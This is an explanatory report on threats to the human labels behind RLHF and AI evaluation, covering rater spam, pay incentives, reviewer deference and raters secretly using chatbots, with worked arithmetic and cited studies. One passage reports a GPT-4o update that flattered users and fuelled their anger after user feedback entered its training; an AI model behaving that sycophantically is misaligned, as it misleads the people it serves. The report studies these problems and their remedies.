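# Threats to the integrity of the human labels that AI oversight relies on

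## Where human labels enter AI oversight and what can go wrong with them

AI developers use human judgements to train their models and to check how the finished models behave. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text, and at that stage it tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Developers then pay people to compare, score, criticise and write responses, and train the model further on the results. A label is one recorded judgement of this kind. A rater is anyone whose judgement becomes a label, whether a contractor, a crowd worker who takes small jobs online, an expert, or a user of the finished product.

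Anyone who uses human labels assumes that a person looked at the material and reported what they thought. But a rater can click through a task without reading it, pass it to a chatbot, let a stranger use the account, or choose answers to change the model. Developers rely on labels most where no automatic check exists, such as when judging the quality of a story or the tone of advice, so false labels there are also hard to notice.

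### From prompt to trained model

The best-known use of labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow requests. Second, they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses as people would. Third, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The preferences collected in the second step are labels, each recording which of two responses a rater judged better.

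Companies rarely publish how they collect such labels. The chip maker NVIDIA is a partial exception, and its paper *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in some detail. Each label in the dataset began with a prompt from one of two public collections of chatbot conversations. Two language models from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. Three to five raters independently placed the pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared neither response valid, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

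NVIDIA found these raters through vendors, firms that recruit and manage raters for AI developers. Scale AI supplied raters for general, scientific and programming prompts, and Translated supplied them for prompts in languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. A vendor may also have reviewers check the raters' work before it reaches the customer. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier dataset in the same series, Scale AI put every label through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks.

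Wang and colleagues then deleted any item that even one rater had called invalid. For each remaining item, they kept the three labels that agreed most closely, dropped the item if those three were still more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them into one score. This left 40,476 items. Agreement in the finished dataset was high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the team acknowledges that this is partly due to the filtering. The choice of vendor may also have affected the labels. Scale AI's raters mostly gave firm verdicts, while Translated's mostly gave mild ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two firms train people differently, though easier prompts could also explain the difference.

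The team trained a reward model on the English-language items and used it to train Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. On Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user prompts, the model's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

Commercial collection works similarly. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, with the early ones used mainly for calibration and more likely to be discarded. Lambert also puts the price of a human preference label at about a dollar or more, compared with less than a cent for an AI model's opinion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers repeatedly update the preference data and the reward models. A bad label can therefore influence the responses that later raters judge.

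### What the reward model learns

Raters supply comparisons, and the reward model has to supply a score for each response. Developers mostly bridge the gap with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains it through games: each player has a fixed ability, each game is partly chance, and the results of many games yield an estimate of the abilities. With responses in place of players, and s(A) and s(B) for their scores, the chance that a rater prefers A is

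P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give A 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from the recorded choices. For each label, the developer computes the probability that the current scores give to the recorded choice and adjusts the reward model to raise it. (Formally, training minimises the average of −log P over the dataset, where P is this probability.) This moves the predicted win rates towards the win rates in the human data, according to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025). If raters prefer A to B in four comparisons out of five, the best-fitting lead for A is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, because the formula converts that lead to a probability of 80%.

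The reward model therefore learns to predict which response the recorded choices are likely to favour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that this approximates preferences, since nobody observes the true reward, and that the pooled score depends on which raters the developer sampled. The formula doesn't account for how a choice was made, so a random click counts as much as a verdict that took ten minutes. The damage from random clicks depends on how many there are and which comparisons they affect.

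### Other judgements that developers rely on

Demonstrations, which are ideal responses for the model to imitate, usually come before preference labels. Experts write some of these demonstrations. Lambert reports that text from stronger models has largely replaced human demonstrations except on the hardest problems, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge uses to score responses. Models now write many rubrics from human instructions, and a mistaken criterion affects every response scored with it.

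People test models as well as train them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that records company policies, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of its crowd workers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people produced these chats on Anthropic's human feedback platforms in eleven months, and that outside vendors did the vetting. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which is based partly on leaked documents, reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and criticise a set of candidate responses.

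Users also label a model's responses when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company added these labels to the reward signals for an April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI started withdrawing it four days after the rollout began. The company concluded that several changes, including the use of user feedback, had together weakened the main reward signal. Before the launch, some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update.

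### The four conditions of label integrity

Most of those thumbs were presumably honest. Whether a label is genuine is a separate matter from whether it is right, or whether training on it is wise. A label has integrity when it is the sincere judgement of the person credited with it, made by doing the task as set, and stored unaltered. That amounts to four conditions:

1. The right person made the judgement. If a vendor sells a nurse's opinion, a nurse gave it, and nobody else was using the nurse's account.
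2. The rater did the task, which for a preference label means reading both responses and applying the instructions.
3. The answer is what the rater concluded, even if another answer would have paid better or pushed the model in a direction the rater liked.
4. The record still shows that answer. A developer may average labels or drop outliers by a stated rule, as NVIDIA did. A reviewer who overwrites a label and leaves the rater's name on it breaks the condition, even if the new answer is better.

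A label is corrupted when any of the four conditions fails. The definition depends on where a label came from, so a corrupted label can still be correct. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) takes a similar position on the first condition. It draws on a review of 132 publications and ten interviews to identify five sources of problems with labels: error, ambiguous instructions, items that lack the necessary information, subjectivity, and identity. Identity is the source when a label's quality depends on who made it, regardless of the label's content. The paper's example is an AI-generated label in a task meant to elicit human preferences.

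### Noise, incompetence, bias and disagreement

Honest raters can also produce bad labels, and a developer who misdiagnoses the cause will choose the wrong remedy. Harvey and colleagues cite managers who treated every case of low agreement as rater error and refused to pay large numbers of people, when vague instructions or unanswerable items were the more likely cause.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to take honest error apart:

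error = difficulty of the item + stable tendencies of the rater + circumstances of the moment

Noise is honest error that varies from rater to rater and tends to cancel when a developer combines labels. It belongs mostly to the last term. For example, a tired rater may misread a sentence that a fresh one gets right. Incompetence and bias belong to the middle term. A rater without medical training may misjudge the same health claim every time, and one with strong political convictions may lean the same way across many items. Adding raters reduces such errors only if the new raters don't share them, and some biases are widespread. Lambert lists preferences for long answers and flattery among the biases that pass from preference data into models.

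This sum has no separate term for corruption. Random clicking would look like a run of bad moments, and deliberate slanting would look like a stable tendency. To tell either from honest error, a developer often needs evidence of the rater's behavior as well as their answers.

Raters can disagree without any of them making an error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three can be sincere, and distinguishing this kind of disagreement from unreliable labeling is itself a statistical problem.

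Ghafouri and colleagues also discuss a kind of label that doesn't fit the definition easily. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion. A rater who has no preference between two bland greetings, and picks one because the form requires an answer, has done the task and deceived nobody. It seems fairer to call this noise than corruption, since the question is at fault. But it may not average out as noise is supposed to. In tests on two preference datasets, they found that inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

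### Three test cases

If a rater picks Response 1 without reading either response, and Response 1 happens to be better, the label is correct but still corrupt, because the rater didn't do the task. The rater was right by luck, and someone who clicks randomly between two responses will be right only about half the time. The corruption rate (ε) is the share of labels in a dataset that lack integrity. If ε is 20% and all of the corruption is random clicking, only about 10% of the labels will be wrong because of it, so a developer who counts wrong answers will miss about half of the corrupt labels.

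A physician might spend ten minutes comparing two answers about a drug interaction, overlook an error, and prefer the answer that contains it. This label has integrity, but it may well do more harm than the lucky click. The sensible response is to have a second physician compare the answers.

A sincere label that breaks the guidelines is harder to place. Wang and colleagues told raters of computer code to consider whether it had enough explanatory comments. Suppose a programmer who thinks comments are clutter reads that instruction, ignores it, and marks the bare version as better. The opinion is sincere, but it answers a different question from the one on the form, so the second condition fails. (Had the programmer misread a vague instruction in good faith, it would be an honest mistake.)

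How much the breach matters depends on the role raters play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule the programmer. They may instead supply evidence about some fact, and the stray label could then be worth keeping, since many experienced programmers objecting to one instruction is a reason to doubt it. Or raters may have authority as representatives of the public. On that view, the task should ask for their own preference, and a guideline that dictates the answer defeats the purpose. Lambert treats it as an open question whether professional raters follow the preferences in their instructions or their own values.

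### Five raters and one question

Developers pay several people for the same judgement because independent errors tend to cancel. Suppose five raters answer a yes/no question that has a definite answer, such as whether a response contains a factual error. Each is right 80% of the time, and the developer takes the majority answer. The majority is correct when three, four or all five raters are right:

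(10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²) + (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942

Five raters who are each wrong one time in five thus give a majority that is wrong about one time in seventeen. This reasoning is named after Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Coyne considers it defensible for questions of fact, but not for community standards, where the developer wants to know how opinion divides.

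The gain from 80% to 94.2% depends on raters making mistakes independently, so that one rater's mistake on a given question doesn't make another's more likely. Mistakes can be correlated without any corruption, because some questions are hard for everyone. If each rater is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 65% of the time on the other half, the average is still 80%, but the majority is right only 88.2% of the time. Corruption can remove the gain entirely. If all five raters copy their answers from one source that is right 80% of the time, the majority is also right 80% of the time.

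The copied labels would also agree on every question, whereas five independent raters would be unanimous on only about a third of them. According to Harvey and colleagues, many labelling teams use agreement as their main signal of quality. By that measure, the copied batch would look better than the independent one.

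## Spam, low effort and the pay that encourages them

Spam labels are those a rater gives without judging the item, so they carry no information about it. A rater who earns a fixed sum per task can answer a yes/no question in two seconds without reading the item, and the label will look like any other.

### The confusion matrix of a spammer

A confusion matrix describes how reliable a rater is. It has a row for each true answer and a column for each answer the rater might give, and each cell holds the chance of that answer given that truth. In the example of the five raters, the question was whether a response contains a factual error. A rater who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of response has this matrix:

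| | Rater answers "yes" | Rater answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Response contains an error | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Response contains no error | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Sensitivity is the chance of a "yes" when there is an error (top left), and specificity is the chance of a "no" when there is none (bottom right).

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, define a spammer as a rater whose answer is independent of the true one. When asked whether a response contains an error, such a rater is equally likely to say "yes" whether or not it does. If the chance of a "yes" is 0.3, the rater's sensitivity is 0.3 and specificity is 0.7. The two add up to 1 for every spammer. The same definition applies when there are more than two possible answers. For example, a rater who picks among three categories with chances of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, whatever the true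 category, is also a spammer.

A developer learns nothing from a spammer's label. Suppose one response in five contains an error, so the odds of an error are 1 to 4. If a rater who is right 80% of the time says a response contains an error, the odds rise to 1 to 1, because that rater is four times as likely to say so when there is an error as when there is none (0.8 against 0.2). A spammer is equally likely to say so either way, so the odds stay at 1 to 4.

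Raykar and Yu score raters by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)², which is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect rater. A rater who is wrong 90% of the time scores 0.64, the same as one who is right 90% of the time, because a developer who notices the pattern can reverse the answers. Raters who give wrong answers on purpose are therefore a different problem from spam.

A careful rater can also produce a matrix with identical rows. A layperson who tries hard to check a claim about organic chemistry might have the same matrix as someone clicking at random, and Raykar and Yu count raters who misunderstand the criteria as spammers too. The definition used here is narrower and covers only raters who did not judge the item. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers disagree about which careless or deliberate behaviour counts as spam, and about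 whether spammers answer too randomly or too uniformly.

### Random clicks, constant answers and skimming

The table below compares four raters, again assuming that one response in five contains an error. The skimmer is an invented rater who reads fast, catches the glaring errors and misses most others. The last column shows the share of real errors that the majority catches when two raters of the given type join three careful ones.

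| Rater | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum | Answers that are right | Errors the five catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 80% | 94.2% |
| Random clicker | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 82.4% |
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 80% | 51.2% |
| Skimmer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 80% | 77.3% |

With two random clickers among the five, the majority is right in three situations: all three careful raters are right, two are right and at least one clicker guesses correctly, or one is right and both clickers guess correctly. That gives

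0.512 + (0.384 × 0.75) + (0.096 × 0.25) = 0.824

Three careful raters alone would reach 89.6%, so the developer has paid for two extra labels per question that make the answer worse.

Raters who always give the same answer do more harm, but overall accuracy doesn't show it. A panel with two raters who always answer "no" is right on 89.6% of all questions, because most responses contain no error, but it misses almost half of the errors.

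Skimmed answers still carry some information, so skimming is not strictly spam, but the labels lack integrity because the rater has not done the task as set. The table probably understates the damage because it treats skimmers' mistakes as independent. Raters in a hurry may well rely on the same cues, such as length or a confident tone, and so miss the same errors.

Real spammers answer less randomly than textbook accounts suggest. Fleisig and colleagues studied two datasets that still contained the answers of raters whom the original researchers had flagged as spammers. The flagged raters made up 19 of 123 (15%) in a dataset on harmful language and 40 of 207 (19%) in a survey of workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most of them had answer patterns within the ordinary range, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly.

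These percentages are a weak guide to commercial preference data. The team considered 22 datasets and found only these two usable, partly because researchers often lose or discard the spam they remove. Every rater in these two datasets also answered every question. When raters can take as many tasks as they like, spammers produce more than their share of the labels. For example, if one rater in twenty clicks through at ten times the normal speed, that rater supplies about a third of the labels.

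### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

*Inc.*, an American business magazine, obtained internal documents from Scale AI, one of the vendors that NVIDIA used, and Landymore summarises its findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The documents concern "Bulba Experts", a programme to train Google's AI systems that called for experts in the relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with spam, which the documents describe as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

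The spammers were independent contractors who worked through Scale AI's platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers still got paid because there were too few people to track them down. Some who were caught came back by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. A former Remotasks manager said nobody verified that contractors had the degrees clients asked for. The manager also recalled that the team assigning the work once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, where they spammed every task.

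Scale AI's countermeasures were crude. Memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, and advised supervisors to run submissions through a tool meant to detect text written by ChatGPT. A spokesperson told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that Scale AI had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything went to customers.

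Both accounts could be largely true. The documents and the former contractors describe the work submitted to the company, while the company's reply concerns the data it delivered. Neither side said what share of the data Google received was corrupted. Much of this spam was also written text, in which a reviewer can quickly spot gibberish. A random choice between two responses is much harder to detect.

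### When clicking pays better than judging

Much of this behaviour is a response to pay. Incentive misalignment means that the label that pays best is not the honest one. For spam, the simplest case is a rater who earns the same for a click as for a careful judgement, and whom the developer dismisses if it notices. A rater who cares only about money will then do the work if

chance of being caught × value of the job lost > effort saved

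The value of the job is what the rater would lose by having to leave it. It is high if the work is steady and better than the alternatives, and low if a similar job is easy to find.

Suppose a comparison takes ten minutes to do properly and one minute to click through, and the rater's time is worth $15 an hour. Clicking through saves nine minutes, or $2.25. If the developer checks one task in twenty against a known answer, and a random click between two responses is right half the time, the chance of being caught is 2.5% per task. Losing the job must then cost the rater more than $90 ($2.25 ÷ 0.025) to deter clicking through. A rater with 29 paid hours a week earns $435, so the threat of losing even one week's work is enough. But a banned rater who can set up a new account for $20 worth of time and trouble loses only that $20, and the chance of being caught would have to exceed 11% per task.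 On the last day of a project, the rater has almost no future pay to lose, so almost no amount of checking is enough.

This arithmetic understates the developer's problem, because careful raters also make mistakes. If they are wrong one time in five, the same checks will catch them on 1% of tasks. Clicking therefore adds only 1.5 percentage points to the risk of dismissal, so the job must be worth $150 to deter it. The job is unlikely to be worth much if one wrong answer on a check can end it, since a careful rater would then last about 100 tasks on average, or 17 hours. A developer would do better to dismiss raters only after a pattern of wrong answers, but spammers would keep earning in the meantime.

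Many people do honest work even when nobody is checking. The condition shows where a developer depends on their conscience.

### Pay, time limits and reviewers

Raters' own accounts suggest that the job often pays poorly. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. The median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. One worker, Kirn Gill II, who rates search quality for Google products, described the people behind AI systems as "low paid people who are not even treated as humans".

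Unpaid time is common elsewhere too. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a 2022 study in which workers in the Global South spent 22.7 hours a week on their platform, 7.8 of them unpaid. At that rate, a nominal wage of $15 an hour comes to less than $10. Under the deterrence condition, unpaid hours matter because they reduce what workers lose if they lose the job.

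Time limits can make honest work impossible. More than half of the surveyed workers who had a time allowance felt that it was often too short to complete the task accurately. A rater given five minutes for a ten-minute comparison has to skim or overrun, and has a reason to skim if overrunning means losing money or access to work. Threatening dismissal does not help, because the rater could be dismissed for either choice. In addition, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they were not adequately trained, and labels from such tasks may be bad even when the rater does their best.

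Looking closely at disturbing material can also distress raters, which gives them a reason besides saving time to click without looking. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025) quotes Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan worker who describes spending whole days looking at dead bodies and crime scenes without mental health support.

The survey is limited evidence of label quality. Its sponsors campaign for better working conditions, and it measured what workers thought of their work, not how accurate that work was.

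The union's report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one way workers lack control. A rater who does not know the standard can still learn from what reviewers reject. Suppose a rater has read two responses carefully and thinks the shorter one is better, but expects four reviewers in five to favour the longer one. The task pays $2.50 if the reviewer agrees with the label and nothing if the reviewer rejects it. The honest label then earns $0.50 on average and the dishonest one $2.00. The rater has spent the full ten minutes on the task and will still record the wrong preference, so the label lacks integrity.

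Over time, raters can learn to predict what the reviewer will accept instead of judging the responses themselves. They may avoid extreme ratings, favour whichever response looks more thorough, and write the kind of justification that has passed before. The resulting labels would look consistent, but thousands of comparisons would reflect the tastes of a few reviewers. This might partly explain why Scale AI's verdicts in NVIDIA's data are firm and Translated's are mild, though nobody has shown that it does. Paying raters for agreement with their peers can also tempt them to predict rather than judge.

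### Why better AI suggestions weaken the incentive to check

Many labelling tools show the rater a label suggested by an AI model, to confirm or correct. This saves time, but it makes accepting the suggestion the easiest way to be right. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which a firm must pay people more to keep looking for an AI system's errors as those errors become rarer. A firm may then rationally rely on the AI alone, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result to every pay scheme based only on accuracy and proposes a solution.

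In their model, the AI suggestion is wrong with probability p. A rater who makes effort e finds and corrects an error with probability q(e), so the submitted label is right with probability

1 − p × (1 − q(e))

If a rater who makes no effort corrects nothing, their accuracy is 1 − p, so effort can raise accuracy by at most p.

Suppose checking an AI's suggestion catches every error, but a rater will check only if it raises their expected pay by at least $1. If the developer pays a fixed sum for each correct label, a rater who accepts suggestions unchecked misses that sum only when the AI is wrong. The sum must therefore be at least $1 divided by the AI's error rate. That is $5 if the AI is wrong one time in five, $100 if it is wrong one time in a hundred, and $1,000 if it is wrong one time in a thousand. The developer also pays this on nearly every label, since nearly every label is right.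 Paying only for a random sample of labels does not save money, because the payment for each sampled label has to rise to match.

Yin and colleagues prove that expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate, whenever it is a linear function of correct answers. For more elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for a near-perfect record, they prove only that pay must grow without limit, and at least as fast as log(1/p) for a rater who values every extra dollar equally. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold while its logarithm triples. Both results cover bonuses for agreeing with other raters. They also cover gold questions (items with known answers hidden among the ordinary ones) if the AI's suggestions are as accurate on those items as elsewhere.

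The general proof also requires a single pay schedule to work at every level of AI accuracy. A developer who knows the error rate could adjust the schedule to match and judge raters on large batches. At an error rate of 1%, a rater who accepts everything will miss about ten errors in 1,000 labels, while one who checks everything will miss almost none. A moderate bonus for a clean batch might therefore be enough. But someone has to establish the right answers to all 1,000 items, and the batch must grow tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold.

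As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. On a small random share of items, called sentinel tasks, the developer knows the right answer and makes the AI suggest a wrong one. A rater who corrects it earns a bonus. If 5% of items are sentinels and the bonus is $20, checking an item earns an average of $1, just enough to compensate for the effort. That average is the same whether the AI is otherwise wrong one time in five or one time in a thousand.

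The scheme works only if raters cannot recognise the sentinels without checking them. Developers can reuse real AI mistakes that people have corrected, which look natural but are in limited supply. They can also alter correct suggestions, which is easier at scale but may produce errors that look artificial. With numerical labels, a small alteration can pass as an acceptable answer and a large one is obvious.

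The evidence for the remedy is still theoretical. Yin and colleagues applied their full method, which also chooses which items are worth labelling, to a political survey and a protein dataset. It cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 80% and 70% respectively, but the raters were simulated and behaved according to the model's assumptions. Sentinels also require a right answer, which many preference comparisons lack. The developer also has to control the suggestions, because a rater who consults a private chatbot will not see the planted errors. For that case, the team proposes picking items that AI models get wrong, which risks distorting the dataset.

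This worry has some experimental support. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés, some of them with AI recommendations of varying quality. Collins recounts in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its advice blindly, while those with the weaker AI, which was 75% accurate, stayed more alert. People who label AI responses face a similar temptation to save effort, although their task differs from screening résumés.

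### A labour problem or a policing problem

Critics of the industry blame bad labels on working conditions, arguing that people who are underpaid, rushed and untrained will not produce careful judgements. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told AlgorithmWatch that the platforms have been "predicated on wage theft" from the beginning. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an article by the law firm King & Siegel, reports that the company settled claims that it had misclassified its California workers as contractors, while denying liability. The remedies these critics propose are better pay, realistic time limits, training and clear standards.

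The alternative is to treat bad labels as cheating and watch raters more closely. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries against Scale AI over its Outlier platform, which has more than 900,000 freelancers. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Workers must also submit identity documents and a video of their face. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, and that regulators had not established any wrongdoing as of early November.

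Low pay alone does not explain the Bulba episode, in which "People made so much money," as one former contributor told *Inc.* Where anyone can join and few get caught, a higher rate per task makes clicking through tasks carelessly more profitable. Higher pay deters spam only if the work lasts and banned raters cannot return, so it depends on some policing.

How well checks prevent bad labels depends on working conditions. Checks can make a spammer more likely to lose the job, but that is little deterrent if the job isn't worth keeping. They also backfire when they penalize honest raters. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI's own files listed some workers as "mistakenly banned". Closer monitoring also can't fix a time limit that forces people to skim, or a reviewer who rejects honest answers.

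Tentatively, then, the labour view seems to better explain skimming and deference to reviewers, while the policing view seems to better explain outright spam on open platforms. A proper test would randomly give some raters better pay or more time and compare their labels with everyone else's. Neither the union survey nor the *Inc.* documents provide that comparison. Country bans like those in the Scale AI memos look poor on either view, because they take work from honest raters in Kenya or Egypt, while a spammer can use a VPN to appear to be somewhere else.

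## Raters who secretly use AI

A rater who finds a task slow can paste it into a chatbot and submit the chatbot's answer. Unlike a random click, this label depends on the item's content and is often right, but it comes from an AI system that the developer did not mean to use.

Undisclosed AI use is when an AI system supplies judgement that the rater was asked to provide, without the developer's knowledge. The resulting label fails the first condition of integrity, because the person credited with the judgement did not make it. AI use is permitted assistance if the developer has allowed it and can take it into account. Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, similarly says that AI help may be acceptable if it is transparent and fits the researcher's goals.

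Many tasks have no rule about using AI. A rater who uses a chatbot on one of them may have done nothing dishonest, but the label is still corrupt if the developer needed a person's judgement.

### Where assistance ends

One way to tell whether a chatbot supplied any of the judgement behind a label is to ask whether the label would have been different if the chatbot had favoured the other answer.

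Grammar correction is usually harmless by this test, because a rater who prefers Response 2 and has a program tidy the explanation has still made the choice. Correction matters more when the wording itself will be used, as in a demonstration for the model to imitate. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even light AI editing can change what a text means. It also reports a survey of researchers on which AI use they would accept from crowd workers who write free-text answers. Of the 120 who replied, 22 accepted help with grammar and polish, and 14 said that AI use was never acceptable.

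Some employers forbid even grammar tools. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes an internal document that bars people who review OpenAI contractors' work from using any AI, "including Grammarly and AI translation". A blanket ban makes some sense because a judgement that a person wrote and AI polished looks like one that AI generated. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) counts both as AI use for that reason.

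AI translation can distort a label when raters use it to read the responses they are judging. A Portuguese speaker who reads two English responses this way is judging the translations, which may hide rude or clumsy wording. That could decide a label about tone, though it may not affect one about factual accuracy. Raters who only use AI to translate their own comments into English still make the judgement themselves.

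Asking a chatbot for a fact is harder to classify. If the question is whether a response contains a factual error, as with the five raters, a rater who puts that question to a chatbot has handed over the task. A rater who only asks when a treaty was signed, and then looks up the treaty, has used the chatbot as a search engine. But if the rater doesn't check the date, and it is the only doubtful claim in the response, the chatbot has effectively decided the label. NVIDIA's rule for its raters, which allowed web searches but no language models, avoids most of this problem, although search engines now often show an AI-written answer above the links.

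Suggestions from the developer's own tool can replace a rater's judgement, even though accepting them is not undisclosed AI use. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers tag quotations from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people tagged each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw tags suggested by a language model. They were no faster than the others, but most felt more confident, and they accepted so many suggestions that the overall pattern of tags changed significantly. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others, so there is little sign that they had stopped reading. Raters who follow the rules can therefore still produce labels that depend on one AI system. But the developer knows which system it was and can collect some labels without suggestions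 for comparison.

### How common it is

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early estimate of secret AI use by raters in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words, which is laborious for a person but easy for a chatbot. They collected 46 summaries from 44 workers. To detect AI use, they trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for a study before ChatGPT existed and summaries that ChatGPT wrote for the same task. The classifier correctly identified the source of 99% of test examples.

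The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) at least a 50% chance of being AI-written, and 15 (33%) at least a 98% chance. The study's estimate of 33–46% comes from these two thresholds. Because the sample was small, the confidence intervals for the two figures together span 20% to 61%. Keystroke logs gave the classifier some support. At the stricter threshold, it flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

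The group repeated the task on Prolific four to six weeks later. According to *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, about a third of 161 workers used AI when the instructions did not mention it. A second experiment tested deterrents on 720 workers. Without deterrents, an estimated 27.6% used AI. This fell to 15.9% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use it and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. Asking them to summarise "in your own words" made almost no difference. However, workers who received the direct request wrote summaries that kept fewer of the important keywords.

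Other researchers have asked workers whether they use AI. Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, surveyed workers on three platforms at two points in time. Reported use was stable, and much higher on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific or Clickworker. Zulkey (2024) reports that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions, though the share of answers involving AI could be much smaller. Workers probably also underreport their use. In the Prolific experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers whom the strictest checks had flagged admitted using AI.

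Estimates from 2025 vary widely, partly because they count different things. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in one Prolific study without bot protection copied or pasted. This figure is better read as an upper limit on AI use, since people also copy and paste for innocent reasons. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a stricter method, which looked for answers that the recorded keystrokes could not have produced. Between May and July 2025, about 9% of 928 Prolific participants gave such answers, despite measures to deter this.

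Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk for using AI, based on copying, pasting and self-reports. Every participant had an approval rating above 98% from earlier work, so a high rating on Mechanical Turk did not guarantee that a worker would answer without AI. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, though they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used it. Another problem was that 29.4% of participants in that group gave worthless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

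These numbers do not show that AI use on Prolific fell from a third in 2023 to a tenth in 2025. Raters are more tempted to use AI to summarise a medical abstract than to write a short survey answer, and checks for pasting miss tools that type the answer into the form. The comparison between platforms is more reliable, because Xu and Malkin used the same survey and checks on both.

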